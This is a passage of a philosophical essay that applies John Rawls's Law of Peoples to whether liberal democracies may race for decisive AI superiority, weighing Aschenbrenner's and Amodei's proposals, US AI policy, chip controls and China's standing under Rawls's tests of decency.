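# Rawls's Law of Peoples as a limit on liberal states seeking decisive AI superiority

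## Rawls's rules for relations among peoples

The Law of Peoples is a theory of international justice by the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). It consists of rules for how a liberal democracy should treat other societies, including non-liberal ones. Rawls made his name with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), about what makes a single democratic society just. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), published near the end of his life, he extended the earlier book's method to relations between societies.

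Rawls's theory bears on whether a liberal state may race for decisive AI superiority, meaning a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate terms to every other state. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) does not discuss AI, so an answer has to come from its general principles and from what Rawls wrote there about power, empire and war.

Rawls aims only to work out the "principles of the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people" (p. 10), so his rules are primarily ones that a liberal society gives itself. He asks whether non-liberal societies could accept them only to make sure that a liberal foreign policy looks reasonable from their side too (pp. 10, 58). He does not want a world government because, like Kant, he expects it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife (p. 36). He hopes instead for a "Society of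 Peoples", his name for all the peoples that follow the Law of Peoples in dealing with one another. He calls this hope a realistic utopia. It is realistic because he thinks such a world could exist with human beings as they are, and utopian because it would be just and would let citizens realise their fundamental interests (p. 7).

### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types (pp. 4, 63). A *liberal people* has a reasonably just constitutional democracy, in which citizens effectively control their government through elections and the government serves their basic interests. Large concentrations of private and corporate power, hidden from public view, must not direct the government (p. 24). A *decent hierarchical people* is not liberal and may give one religion a privileged place, but it does not attack other societies, it honours basic human rights, and it consults all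 the groups within it. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country. He calls liberal and decent peoples together *well-ordered peoples*.

The remaining types of society are not well-ordered. An *outlaw state* treats its own advantage as reason enough for war, or violates basic human rights (p. 90). A *burdened society*'s history or poverty keeps it from becoming well-ordered. A *benevolent absolutism* honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions.

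Rawls holds that liberal peoples owe toleration to decent peoples but not to outlaw states. To tolerate a people is to refrain from military, economic or diplomatic sanctions meant to change it, and also to recognise it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples (p. 59). A liberal society that goes to war for wealth or power becomes, in his terms, an outlaw state (p. 91).

### The eight principles

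The rules themselves are short. In §4.1 (p. 37) Rawls lists eight, which in slightly plainer words are these:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples are to respect that freedom and independence.
2. Peoples are to keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. Peoples are equal, and each is a party to the agreements that bind it.
4. Peoples are not to intervene in one another's affairs.
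5. Peoples may fight in self-defence, but they have no right to start a war for any other reason.
6. Peoples are to honour human rights.
7. Peoples are to observe certain limits on how they conduct a war.
8. Peoples have a duty to assist others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

A race for decisive AI superiority could lead a country to violate the first, third, fourth and fifth principles. A country far enough ahead might leave others independent in name only (the first) or treat them as inferiors in agreements (the third). It might use what it controls to pressure them into changing their institutions (the fourth), or build up more military power than self-defence requires (the fifth). Whether it violates these principles depends on how it uses its lead and, in some cases, how it gained it.

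Rawls took his principles from the history and practice of international law (p. 41). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls*, only the eighth, the duty of assistance, is unfamiliar there. Rawls says the list is incomplete and needs a lot of interpretation (p. 37). Non-intervention, for instance, suits a world of well-ordered peoples, but he qualifies it for outlaw states and grave violations of human rights.

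The numbering of Rawls's principles can mislead, because an earlier list is still in circulation. The book grew out of a lecture he gave in Oxford for Amnesty in February 1993. He was never satisfied with the published lecture, which he thought tried to cover too much, and he finished the longer text in 1997–98 (p. v). The lecture, also titled *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1993), lists seven principles in a different order and omits the duty of assistance. The third principle is self-defence in the lecture and equality in the book, but non-intervention is fourth in both.

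None of Rawls's eight principles bans empire as such. Conquest would violate the first and fifth, but a country might come to rule others in effect without invading anyone, and no principle mentions that case. Rawls's objection to empire comes mostly from his account of what a people is and what it can want.

### Peoples and states

Rawls says "peoples" where most writers on international affairs say "states", and he devotes §2 to explaining why. Part of his explanation concerns the powers that international law gave states. For three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, it allowed them to go to war in pursuit of their own interests and to do as they liked with the populations inside their borders. Rawls denies governments both powers (pp. 25–27). International law had been restricting these powers since the Second World War, and he wanted a theory that would justify the change.

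The rest of the explanation is about motives and relies on Rawls's distinction between the rational and the reasonable. Roughly, an actor is rational if it chooses effective means to its own ends. It is reasonable if it is also willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them provided the others do. A state, in the sense that Rawls contrasts with a people, is only rational. Its main concern is power, and its interests may include winning territory, spreading its religion, gaining prestige or "increasing its relative economic strength" (p. 28). The word "relative" matters because any people may want to be prosperous, but Rawls attributes the wish to gain on others, as an aim in itself, to states.

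A people also has interests, which include protecting its territory, its citizens' safety, its free institutions and its culture (pp. 29, 34). It wants respect as well. Rawls borrows Rousseau's term *amour-propre* for a people's proper pride in its history and achievements, which leads it to insist that others recognise it as an equal. He says the crucial difference between a people and a state is that a just people is fully prepared to give others the same recognition (p. 35). Its self-respect rests on the freedom of its citizens and the justice of its institutions, and does not essentially depend on being superior or inferior to anyone else (p. 48). A society that wanted to rule others would therefore no longer have the interests that make it a people.

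Real countries fall somewhere between the two descriptions, and Rawls did not idealize real democracies. He writes that the United States overturned the democracies of Allende in Chile, Arbenz in Guatemala and Mossadegh in Iran. He says that monopolistic and oligarchic interests prompted the government to act without the public's knowledge, and that rivalry with another superpower made it easy to invoke national security (p. 53).

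One might object that Rawls defines a people as an actor that treats others as equals, which makes "peoples do not seek empire" true by definition and no guide to how any country will behave. His reply is partly historical. He cites the "democratic peace", the finding that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800 (p. 51), and says such societies are satisfied because they can get what they lack through trade and have no state religion to impose (pp. 46–47). That is some evidence, but it covers only war between liberal societies, a small part of what he asks of them. The American Academy in Berlin (2023), announcing a lecture by Michael Doyle, the political scientist on whose work Rawls drew, noted that Rawls's standards for foreign policy are more demanding than those usually associated with the democratic peace. Doyle's lecture addressed whether any Rawlsian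 liberal peoples exist. Rawls concedes that none do if we set the standard very high (p. 75).

So the idea of a people is a poor tool for prediction but works better as a test. When a country that describes itself as a liberal democracy proposes a policy, we can ask whether a people could have that policy or only a state could.

### The second original position

Rawls argues for the eight principles by reusing a thought experiment from *A Theory of Justice* that he called the original position. In it, representatives of citizens choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", that is, without the knowledge that would let them tailor the rules to suit themselves. This screens out bad reasons, such as "I favour this rule because I am rich".

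In the second original position, the parties represent whole peoples, at first only liberal ones, and meet as equals (§3.2, pp. 32–33). No representative knows the size of her people's territory or population, its natural resources, its level of economic development, or its strength relative to other peoples. She does know that conditions at home are good enough for constitutional democracy, because she knows she represents a liberal society.

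Freeman (2007), in a chapter also called *The Law of Peoples*, compares the parties to trustees or legal guardians. Each looks after her own people and is indifferent to the rest. She knows that her aim is to protect her people's ability to keep its own institutions just, rather than to get it as much wealth or power as possible.

Rawls gives trade as one example of how the veil of ignorance affects the rules that representatives choose (p. 43). A representative who knew that her economy was enormous might hold out for terms that favour enormous economies. Behind the veil she does not know its size, so she settles for standards that keep the market free and competitive for all. Likewise, a representative who does not know whether her people is the strongest in the world or among the weakest has good reason to be wary of rules that let the strongest do as they please.

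In the domestic case, Rawls has the parties compare rival theories of justice, but here he gives them only the eight principles. They start from equality among peoples, look for a reason to depart from it, and, he thinks, find none (p. 41). They would reject a principle of maximising the world's total welfare, since no people would agree in advance that benefits to another people could outweigh hardships to itself (p. 40). They would also reject the old rule that a state may go to war for its own interests (pp. 41–42). They do accept some inequalities inside shared organisations, where larger peoples contribute more and receive more. They insist on equal standing, which is compatible with differences in size and wealth, though Rawls does not say here how large those differences can be.

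Freeman reports that some critics find the lack of a menu of alternative principles arbitrary, or even question-begging. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argued that the parties would choose quite different principles if they took account of a global basic structure, roughly the worldwide institutions that affect how every society fares. Others ask why the parties represent peoples rather than every person on earth. Rawls answers that representing persons would treat everyone from the start as a free and equal citizen in the liberal sense. This approach would condemn all non-liberal societies without examining them, and liberal foreign policy would then aim to make all societies liberal gradually (pp. 82–83).

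This dispute is unresolved, and its outcome affects how much the theory constrains a powerful liberal state. A version built on individuals would probably require such a state to share more with the rest of the world than Rawls's version does. It would also leave the state freer to act against societies that are decent but not liberal, which Rawls's version protects more.

On Rawls's account, the parties mostly argue about which of the many possible readings of each principle to adopt (pp. 40, 42). He adds that people can always raise such questions again, and should debate them from the standpoint of the second original position. For cases that Rawls never considered, we can therefore take the relevant principle and ask which reading representatives would accept if they did not know whether their own people was ahead or behind.

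Rawls then repeats the exercise separately for decent peoples (§8.4, pp. 68–70). He concludes that they would adopt the same eight principles, because they are not aggressive and they care about their security, independence and the benefits of trade. Freeman suggests that Rawls may have kept the two rounds separate so that nobody could call the result a bargain between liberal and non-liberal peoples.

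In both rounds the principles must satisfy *reciprocity*, which means that a people may propose only terms it thinks other peoples could reasonably accept (pp. 35, 57). For citizens of one society, Rawls says that they must be able to accept the terms as free and equal persons, and not because someone dominates or manipulates them or because their inferior position puts them under pressure (p. 14). He says that the criterion applies among peoples in the same way (p. 35). If so, a weaker country's signature on an agreement does not show that the terms were fair, because the country may have had no choice but to sign.

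This is also why the veil covers relative strength. A representative who does not know how strong her people is cannot use its strength as leverage, so she has to look for terms that the others could accept on their merits. Actual governments know how strong they are, so a people has to hold itself to the standard without a veil. Rawls expects it to honour fair terms even where it could profit by breaking them (p. 35), but only "when assured that other peoples will do so as well" (p. 25).

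### Ideal and nonideal theory

Rawls divides the theory in two to deal with cases where there is no such assurance. Everything up to this point belongs to what he calls ideal theory. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, ideal theory assumes that all actors are generally willing to comply with the principles and that conditions are favourable enough for them to do so. Nonideal theory drops these assumptions (pp. 5, 89–90). One branch covers outlaw states, which are regimes that refuse to comply, and how well-ordered peoples may defend themselves against them. The other covers burdened societies, which cannot yet become well-ordered and may need help.

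Rawls thinks liberal and decent peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves relatively easily, because they have no reason to fight one another. But as long as there are outlaw states, he thinks these peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold those states at bay (p. 9).

People who defend an AI race usually argue that some dangerous regime will reach decisive AI superiority first, or that it would cheat on any agreement to hold back. They rarely claim that a liberal state would be entitled to dominate a world of well-behaved equals. Their usual arguments are about noncompliance, which Rawls addresses in his nonideal theory, but he does not suspend the rules there. Ideal theory supplies the goal of nonideal theory (p. 90), which in the long run is to bring all societies to honour the Law of Peoples (p. 93), and the policies it looks for must be "morally permissible and politically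 possible as well as likely to be effective" (p. 89).

Anyone who offers an excuse for racing must therefore identify a regime that counts as an outlaw state on Rawls's definition and show that the policy answers the danger from that regime. The ordinary principles still apply to everyone else, including the liberal state's allies and decent peoples that threaten nobody. This is a particular problem for an AI race, because a lead big enough to overpower one outlaw state is very likely a lead over all the other peoples too.

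## What decisive AI superiority means and who argues for it

The United States leads every other country in AI, but it cannot dictate terms to China. Rawls's principles apply very differently to an ordinary lead like this one than to a lead that would leave no other country able to resist, so we need to distinguish the two before judging anyone's policy.

### Ordinary and decisive leads

A country has an ordinary lead in AI if it has better models than its rivals, uses them more widely, or has more compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced AI. This lead brings income and some military advantage, but other countries can still defend themselves, refuse the leading country's requests and look for another supplier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses a larger lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational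 Awareness* (2024). He writes that a country that falls behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth can make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks this would not be true of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field.

A country with a decisive lead could overpower or dictate terms to every other state, including nuclear powers and its own allies, even if it never does so or wants to. The definition doesn't specify how long the lead must last, so a country might be decisively superior for only a few months, though that could be long enough to stop anyone else from catching up.

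Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition, whose military technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had a crushing advantage over Iraq but not decisive superiority, because it could not have done the same to the Soviet Union, which still had nuclear weapons.

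### How a lead might become decisive

Advocates expect an ordinary lead to become decisive in stages. AI speeds up AI research, which widens the lead. The leader uses that lead to build military and cyber power, then uses that power to set terms for others. Each stage depends on the one before it, and any of them could fail.

The process can start only if AI can work out which research ideas are worth trying, as well as write code, and if the improvements it finds don't run out quickly. The coding part has mostly happened. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he estimated that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors autonomously. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations,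 an American think tank, is more cautious. In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), he writes that superintelligence "is not a given", because further progress will require new types of models and may hit unexpected bottlenecks.

When AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader has a smaller fraction of the leader's capability. Suppose the follower is always one year behind. If AI becomes three times as capable each year, the follower has a third of the leader's capability. If it becomes thirty times as capable each year, the follower has a thirtieth. This is roughly why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. But faster research does not automatically put the leader further ahead, because the follower's AI speeds up the follower's research too. The argument also requires that the follower cannot shorten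 the delay by stealing models, copying them or getting more compute.

The American lead is largest in compute. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China about 15 percent. Those figures are now a year and a half old, and Chinese firms have found ways around chip controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on ChinaTechNews.com, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

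Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries. These supply up to a quarter of their computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). If Segal's 15 percent excludes rented chips, China's real share would be nearer 20 percent. The Journal reported that a new American export rule had closed this route in November 2026, but the ChinaTechNews.com commentary argues that the rule closed only part of the route. It also notes that American regulators had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The size of the lead therefore depends on what the American government permits and can enforce, as well as on what American companies build.

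The American lead in models is narrower. Segal counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and 3 European, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. The ChinaTechNews.com commentary accuses Chinese laboratories of using deception to extract the capabilities of American models, and adds that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans want the president to back low-cost American models against growing Chinese competition.

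Advocates usually have in mind a lead much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner calls a two-year lead "healthy", and Amodei compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. For a lead of some months to be decisive, it would have to matter far more than it does today, and soon. Amodei concedes in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to China can delay the country by a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own. If AI starts to improve itself only after China does so, or improves itself slowly, the American lead may shrink before it becomes decisive.

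How much military power better AI would produce is harder to predict. Aschenbrenner imagines a billion automated scientists who compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade, and robot factories that turn out drones by the billion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei was less sure what intelligence could achieve by itself. He expected AI to help build better AI, but thought that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect. Weapons probably run into such limits early, because they need testing and mass production. The country that leads in AI may not lead in production. Aschenbrenner himself says that China is better than the United States at building things, and that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

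Cyberattacks need much less hardware, and the evidence for them is stronger. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, revealed risks to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He concludes that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". I accept that, but it does not follow that the country with the best model could disable another country's armed forces, particularly if the other country is defending itself with a model only a few months older.

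Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because no lead over a nuclear power is decisive while it can retaliate against the leader's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead would remove this threat. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and thousands of interceptors would meet each missile that got through. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the weaker claim that nobody can be confident deterrence would hold. An attacker might use AI to manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or to hack the satellites that detect launches. The attacker might even take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, leaving it no clear moment to retaliate.

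Both accounts are speculative, and nuclear powers would have strong reason to protect their weapons better in the meantime, as Amodei recommends that democracies do. His doubt is a good reason for a country not to rely on nuclear weapons alone against a rival's AI, but a much weaker reason to expect that its own AI could defeat a rival's nuclear weapons.

A government also needs access to the AI that its country's companies build. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while American forces were using its model, Claude, to support operations in Iran. The news agency IANS, in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* (2026), describes the US government as increasingly dependent on private firms to assess and control powerful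 systems.

Finally, a leading state can dictate terms only if the weaker side believes in its power and would rather give in than fight. The leader also has to keep the cooperation of the countries that supply it. For example, the *Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) that the White House announced in December 2026 was the expansion of an Arizona chip factory by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. IANS reports that Washington is also holding a dialogue with China on AI, which it would need less if it could dictate terms.

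### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The best-known proposal for gaining such power comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He argues that democracies need to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He calls his plan an "entente strategy", a term from a paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation.

Under Amodei's strategy, a coalition of democracies would first seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". As the carrot, it would offer more and more countries a share in AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei expects this to isolate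 the worst adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain, in which they "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits and not having to fight a superior foe.

Amodei hopes the advantage could become durable and lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, around the time the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was writing about a final triumph of liberal democracy. 1991 is an odd model for a lasting order, because the order that emerged then did not last. Amodei observes in the same essay that Fukuyama's triumph has not happened and that a second Cold War seems to be on its way.

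Amodei does not use the term "decisive superiority", and in places he asks only for enough strength to avoid conquest. But a coalition that could make its rivals give up competing would have decisive superiority at least over everyone outside it. He also wants democracies to "win the information war" by providing information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

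In *The Adolescence of Technology* he worries more about what could go wrong and is blunter about force. He writes that the only way to respond to autocratic threats is, at some level, to "match and outclass them militarily". In his view, a coalition that achieved predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and democratic intelligence services could use AI to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside. He also raises the possibility that autocracy will become a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists, though he presents this as a stronger version of his position.

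In the same essay, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as his second-greatest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party, because a government could turn AI against its own citizens. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and he wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons. These limits mostly protect the coalition's own citizens and do much less for foreign countries that have to deal with the coalition.

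Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly fills that gap. Each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Countries that stayed outside would not get the chips, and Amodei wants staying outside to become less and less attractive.

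### Aschenbrenner's deal and American policy

Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies led by the United States, but he proposes different terms for autocracies. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of AI and a guarantee that it would not interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks they would agree because they would know they could not win. Amodei's plan also has the weaker side negotiate after it has lost the ability to refuse, but he hopes that the balance of power will gradually tilt the world towards democracy, whereas Aschenbrenner's settlement would leave China's political system alone.

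The American government has declared AI dominance its policy. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, commits the country to "sustain and enhance" its global AI dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, describes a race for global dominance and calls for turning the American advantage into "an enduring global alliance". In a preamble quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

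The military adopted the same language in 2026. A Department of War memo of 9 January is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memo calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and seven "Pace-Setting Projects". In September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House proclaimed an "Era of Super Intelligence" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

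All of this is compatible with seeking decisive superiority, but it doesn't show that the government has a plan to achieve it. Much of the Action Plan is about permits, power grids, factories and exports, and a government can use "dominance" to mean little more than a large market share. The government's page on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards", but this could refer to technical standards, which big exporters often shape. Selling China hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would also be hard to reconcile with seeking decisive superiority over it. However, Trump says in his preamble that there should be no challengers, whereas a market leader normally expects some.

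### Why advocates want it

Advocates of seeking decisive AI superiority mainly fear that an autocracy will achieve it first. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that AI could remove this check. Robots would obey any order, AI systems would read everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty, and a ruler could stay in power with hardly anyone's cooperation. Aschenbrenner concludes that dictatorship, which has never been permanent, might become so. If such a regime also had the strongest military AI, it could impose its will on other countries, perhaps leaving nobody able to free the people under its control.

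Amodei singles out the Chinese Communist Party because China is second in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including to repress the Uyghurs. He also thinks a balance of power would not be enough, because even if no bloc could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people indefinitely, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

On this view, if a democracy holds back, a worse government will gain decisive superiority instead. Advocates doubt that a treaty could prevent this. Aschenbrenner points out that Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could win outright if a few months' lead were enough. Amodei sees no way to enforce an agreement to stop, although he thinks countries might cooperate against biological weapons.

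A comfortable lead might also make AI safer. Developers need time to check that very capable systems are under control, and in a close race they may not take it. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that the United States could use, say, six months of it for safety work without falling behind. Amodei likewise describes the delay that chip controls impose on China as a buffer that gives democracies time to build AI more carefully.

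Another argument for decisive superiority is the hope that it would bring a lasting peace. Aschenbrenner credits American military and economic preeminence for the peace and freedom that his generation takes for granted. He also sees a precedent in nuclear policy, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. He thinks a country with a decisive lead in AI could do the same and prevent a far more destructive arms race.

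Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right. He prefers free societies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes, not because they have better values. This argument is attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with giving one country or alliance power over all the others. If nobody knows which values are right, there is some reason to have several centres of power that can correct one another.

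Both the fear and the hope depend on a lead becoming decisive. If nuclear deterrence holds or followers catch up quickly, a democracy that wins the race cannot impose a lasting peace. But an autocracy that wins cannot conquer the world either, so the most urgent reason for racing is much weaker. The danger of repression inside autocracies remains, but an American lead would not obviously prevent it. Advocates can answer that the stakes are too high to count on deterrence or on followers catching up, and that even a modest chance of permanent tyranny justifies a large effort to avoid it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as against America's own security interests, and he reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

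### Four acts to judge separately

"Racing for AI superiority" covers several different things, and a government can do some of them without the others. It can fund research and build data centres while selling chips to its rivals. It can withhold chips without putting AI into weapons, and it can arm itself without telling anyone else how to live. Rawls's principles apply to each of these acts differently, so a verdict on one does not settle the rest. The four acts are:

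1. **Building the lead:** developing better models, adding compute and spreading the use of AI at home.
2. **Denying it to others:** keeping chips, chip-making equipment, models or know-how from other countries so that they stay behind.
3. **Arming with it:** turning the lead into weapons, cyber capabilities and intelligence that other countries cannot match.
4. **Setting terms:** using the lead to decide what other countries must do, whether by threatening them or by making AI's benefits conditional on their policies or institutions.

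## Which governments are decent and which are outlaws

For Rawls, how strongly a foreign country can object to any of these four acts depends on its kind of government. Decent peoples have the same standing as liberal ones, while outlaw states lose much of the principles' protection. Advocates of the race usually divide the world into democracies and autocracies instead, which groups governments Rawls would treat as equals with governments he would not tolerate.

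### The tests of decency

Rawls gives two criteria for a decent hierarchical people, one about its conduct abroad and one, in several parts, about its legal system (pp. 64–67). Together with the rules on consultation that he adds in §9, they come to five tests:

1. The society has no aggressive aims. It pursues its interests through trade and diplomacy, and if it wants wider influence it respects other societies' independence.
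2. Its law secures a short list of human rights for all its members.
3. Its law imposes real moral duties on everyone in its territory, so that people do not obey only out of fear.
4. Its judges and officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good, and they are willing to defend it in public.
5. Its government consults every group and replies to dissent.

Rawls's list of human rights includes life, with the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and the treatment of similar cases alike (p. 65). In a footnote he counts Articles 3 to 18 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, subject to some questions of interpretation, but classes Article 1, on everyone's equal dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration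 (p. 80, n. 23). The articles on free expression, assembly and elections come just after Article 18, so a government that censors newspapers and never holds an election can still meet this standard. Articles 3 to 18 do ban torture and arbitrary arrest. Article 12 also bans arbitrary interference with privacy and correspondence, so the AI surveillance that Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear might violate even this short list.

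The third and fourth tests, which Rawls adapts from the legal philosopher Philip Soper, separate law from mere force. A slave owner's commands create no moral duty to obey, because slaves are not cooperating with anyone. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials sincerely believe the law serves everyone, so Rawls looks at what they do, especially whether they defend the law in open court. He adds that no official could reasonably believe this while the regime systematically violates people's rights (pp. 66–67).

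Consultation is probably the hardest test to pass. People take part as members of groups rather than as individual voters, and each group is represented by a body that includes some of its members. The rulers decide, but they must weigh what these bodies tell them. If a group objects, officials must address the objection on its merits, and the group may protest again if it can explain why the reply is unsatisfactory (pp. 72, 77). If officials dismiss objectors as too ignorant to understand, the regime is paternalistic rather than decent. Where a society has long oppressed a group such as women, Rawls suggests that most members of the body representing that group should be people whose rights were violated (p. 75).

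Rawls says readers have to judge for themselves whether these are the right tests. He does not claim to prove that they are, but conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept a people that passes them (p. 67). He also leaves room for decent peoples with some other structure, which he does not describe (p. 63).

### Kazanistan

Rawls's invented example, Kazanistan, shows how unequal a decent society can be (pp. 75–78). Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims can hold the highest political and judicial offices. Members of other religions may practise their faith without fear and have a flourishing cultural life of their own. They can also serve in the armed forces, even in the higher ranks of command, which the government hopes will strengthen their loyalty. The rulers have not sought an empire, partly because the country's theologians interpret jihad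 as spiritual and moral rather than military.

Groups raise objections in assemblies, and the government must answer them. Rawls imagines that such dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights, after judges agreed that the old rules did not fit the society's own idea of the common good. Because religious freedom in such a society may be unequal, the society must also let people emigrate and help them do so (p. 74).

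Rawls calls Kazanistan decent rather than perfectly just, and thinks something like it is the best we can realistically hope for (p. 78). In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) calls this a counsel of despair and argues that we need not accept it.

Rawls says that, in practice, a government may be unable to secure even the short list of rights without elections and a free press (p. 75, n. 16). He concedes that if history shows hierarchical regimes are nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made" (p. 79). He asks only whether we can imagine a decent society and whether we should tolerate one if it existed. Freeman thinks no existing society fits the description, so we can ask only how close real governments come to being decent.

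### Two ways to be an outlaw

A regime can be an outlaw state because of its conduct abroad or at home. Rawls's main definition covers regimes that would go to war for their own advantage (p. 90). In a footnote on the same page, he adds states that are not aggressive but have a policy of violating the human rights of certain minorities. He later imagines a developed society, similar to the Aztecs, that harms no law-abiding people but enslaves its own lower class and uses some of them for human sacrifice (p. 93, n. 6).

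This difference matters for an AI race because advocates of seeking a lead want it mainly for protection. A government that goes to war for gain endangers other countries. Persecuting a minority at home may be just as wicked, but it does not by itself show that a government will attack anyone. Rawls blurs the point by calling outlaw states "aggressive and dangerous" (p. 81), though his footnotes allow for outlaws that are neither. What well-ordered peoples may do about an outlaw also depends on which kind it is.

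A benevolent absolutism is not an outlaw, but it fails the tests of decency because it denies its members a meaningful say in politics. Rawls holds that it may go to war in self-defence, because any society that is non-aggressive and honours human rights has that right (p. 92). But according to *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he gives such societies no representative in the second original position and does not accept them as equals. He also defines them inconsistently. Rawls says on page 4 that they honour human rights, but on page 63 that they honour only most of them, which makes it hard to classify a monarchy that respects most rights and violates a few.

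### China

Advocates of a race usually have China in mind as the rival. The best-documented case against it concerns the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim communities in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The UN human rights office began its assessment, OHCHR (2022), after receiving serious allegations from late 2017 onwards, particularly about policies that the Chinese government describes as measures against terrorism and "extremism". Human Rights Watch's *China* (2022) says victims' accounts in the UN report substantiate mass arbitrary detention, torture, cultural persecution and forced labour. The International Service for Human Rights guide *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* quotes the office's conclusion that the abuses "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity".

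China rejects these findings. It describes the camps as vocational training centres, and in 2019 a regional official said all the trainees had graduated. In August 2024 the UN office said many of the problematic laws and policies were still in place.

Torture, arbitrary detention and forced labour all violate rights on Rawls's short list, so condemning them does not require a liberal standard. The UN report's caution that the abuses "may constitute" crimes against humanity makes little difference here, because under Rawls's footnote a policy of violating a minority's basic rights is enough to make a state an outlaw. Unless the report is badly wrong, China has such a policy.

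China's consultation is harder to judge. Chinese officials call their system "whole-process people's democracy" and say it is built on consultation rather than competitive elections. In *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, He and Warren take part of this claim seriously. They describe practices in which the party lets discussion influence its decisions but keeps the power to decide, although they also describe a reversal under Xi Jinping. Rawls does not object to rulers deciding alone after they listen, since Kazanistan's rulers do the same, but the listening must be genuine. Hioe (2026), in the online magazine New Bloom, finds little to suggest that popular participation has made the Chinese government respect the people's will, and notes that almost every state claims to embody the will of its people.

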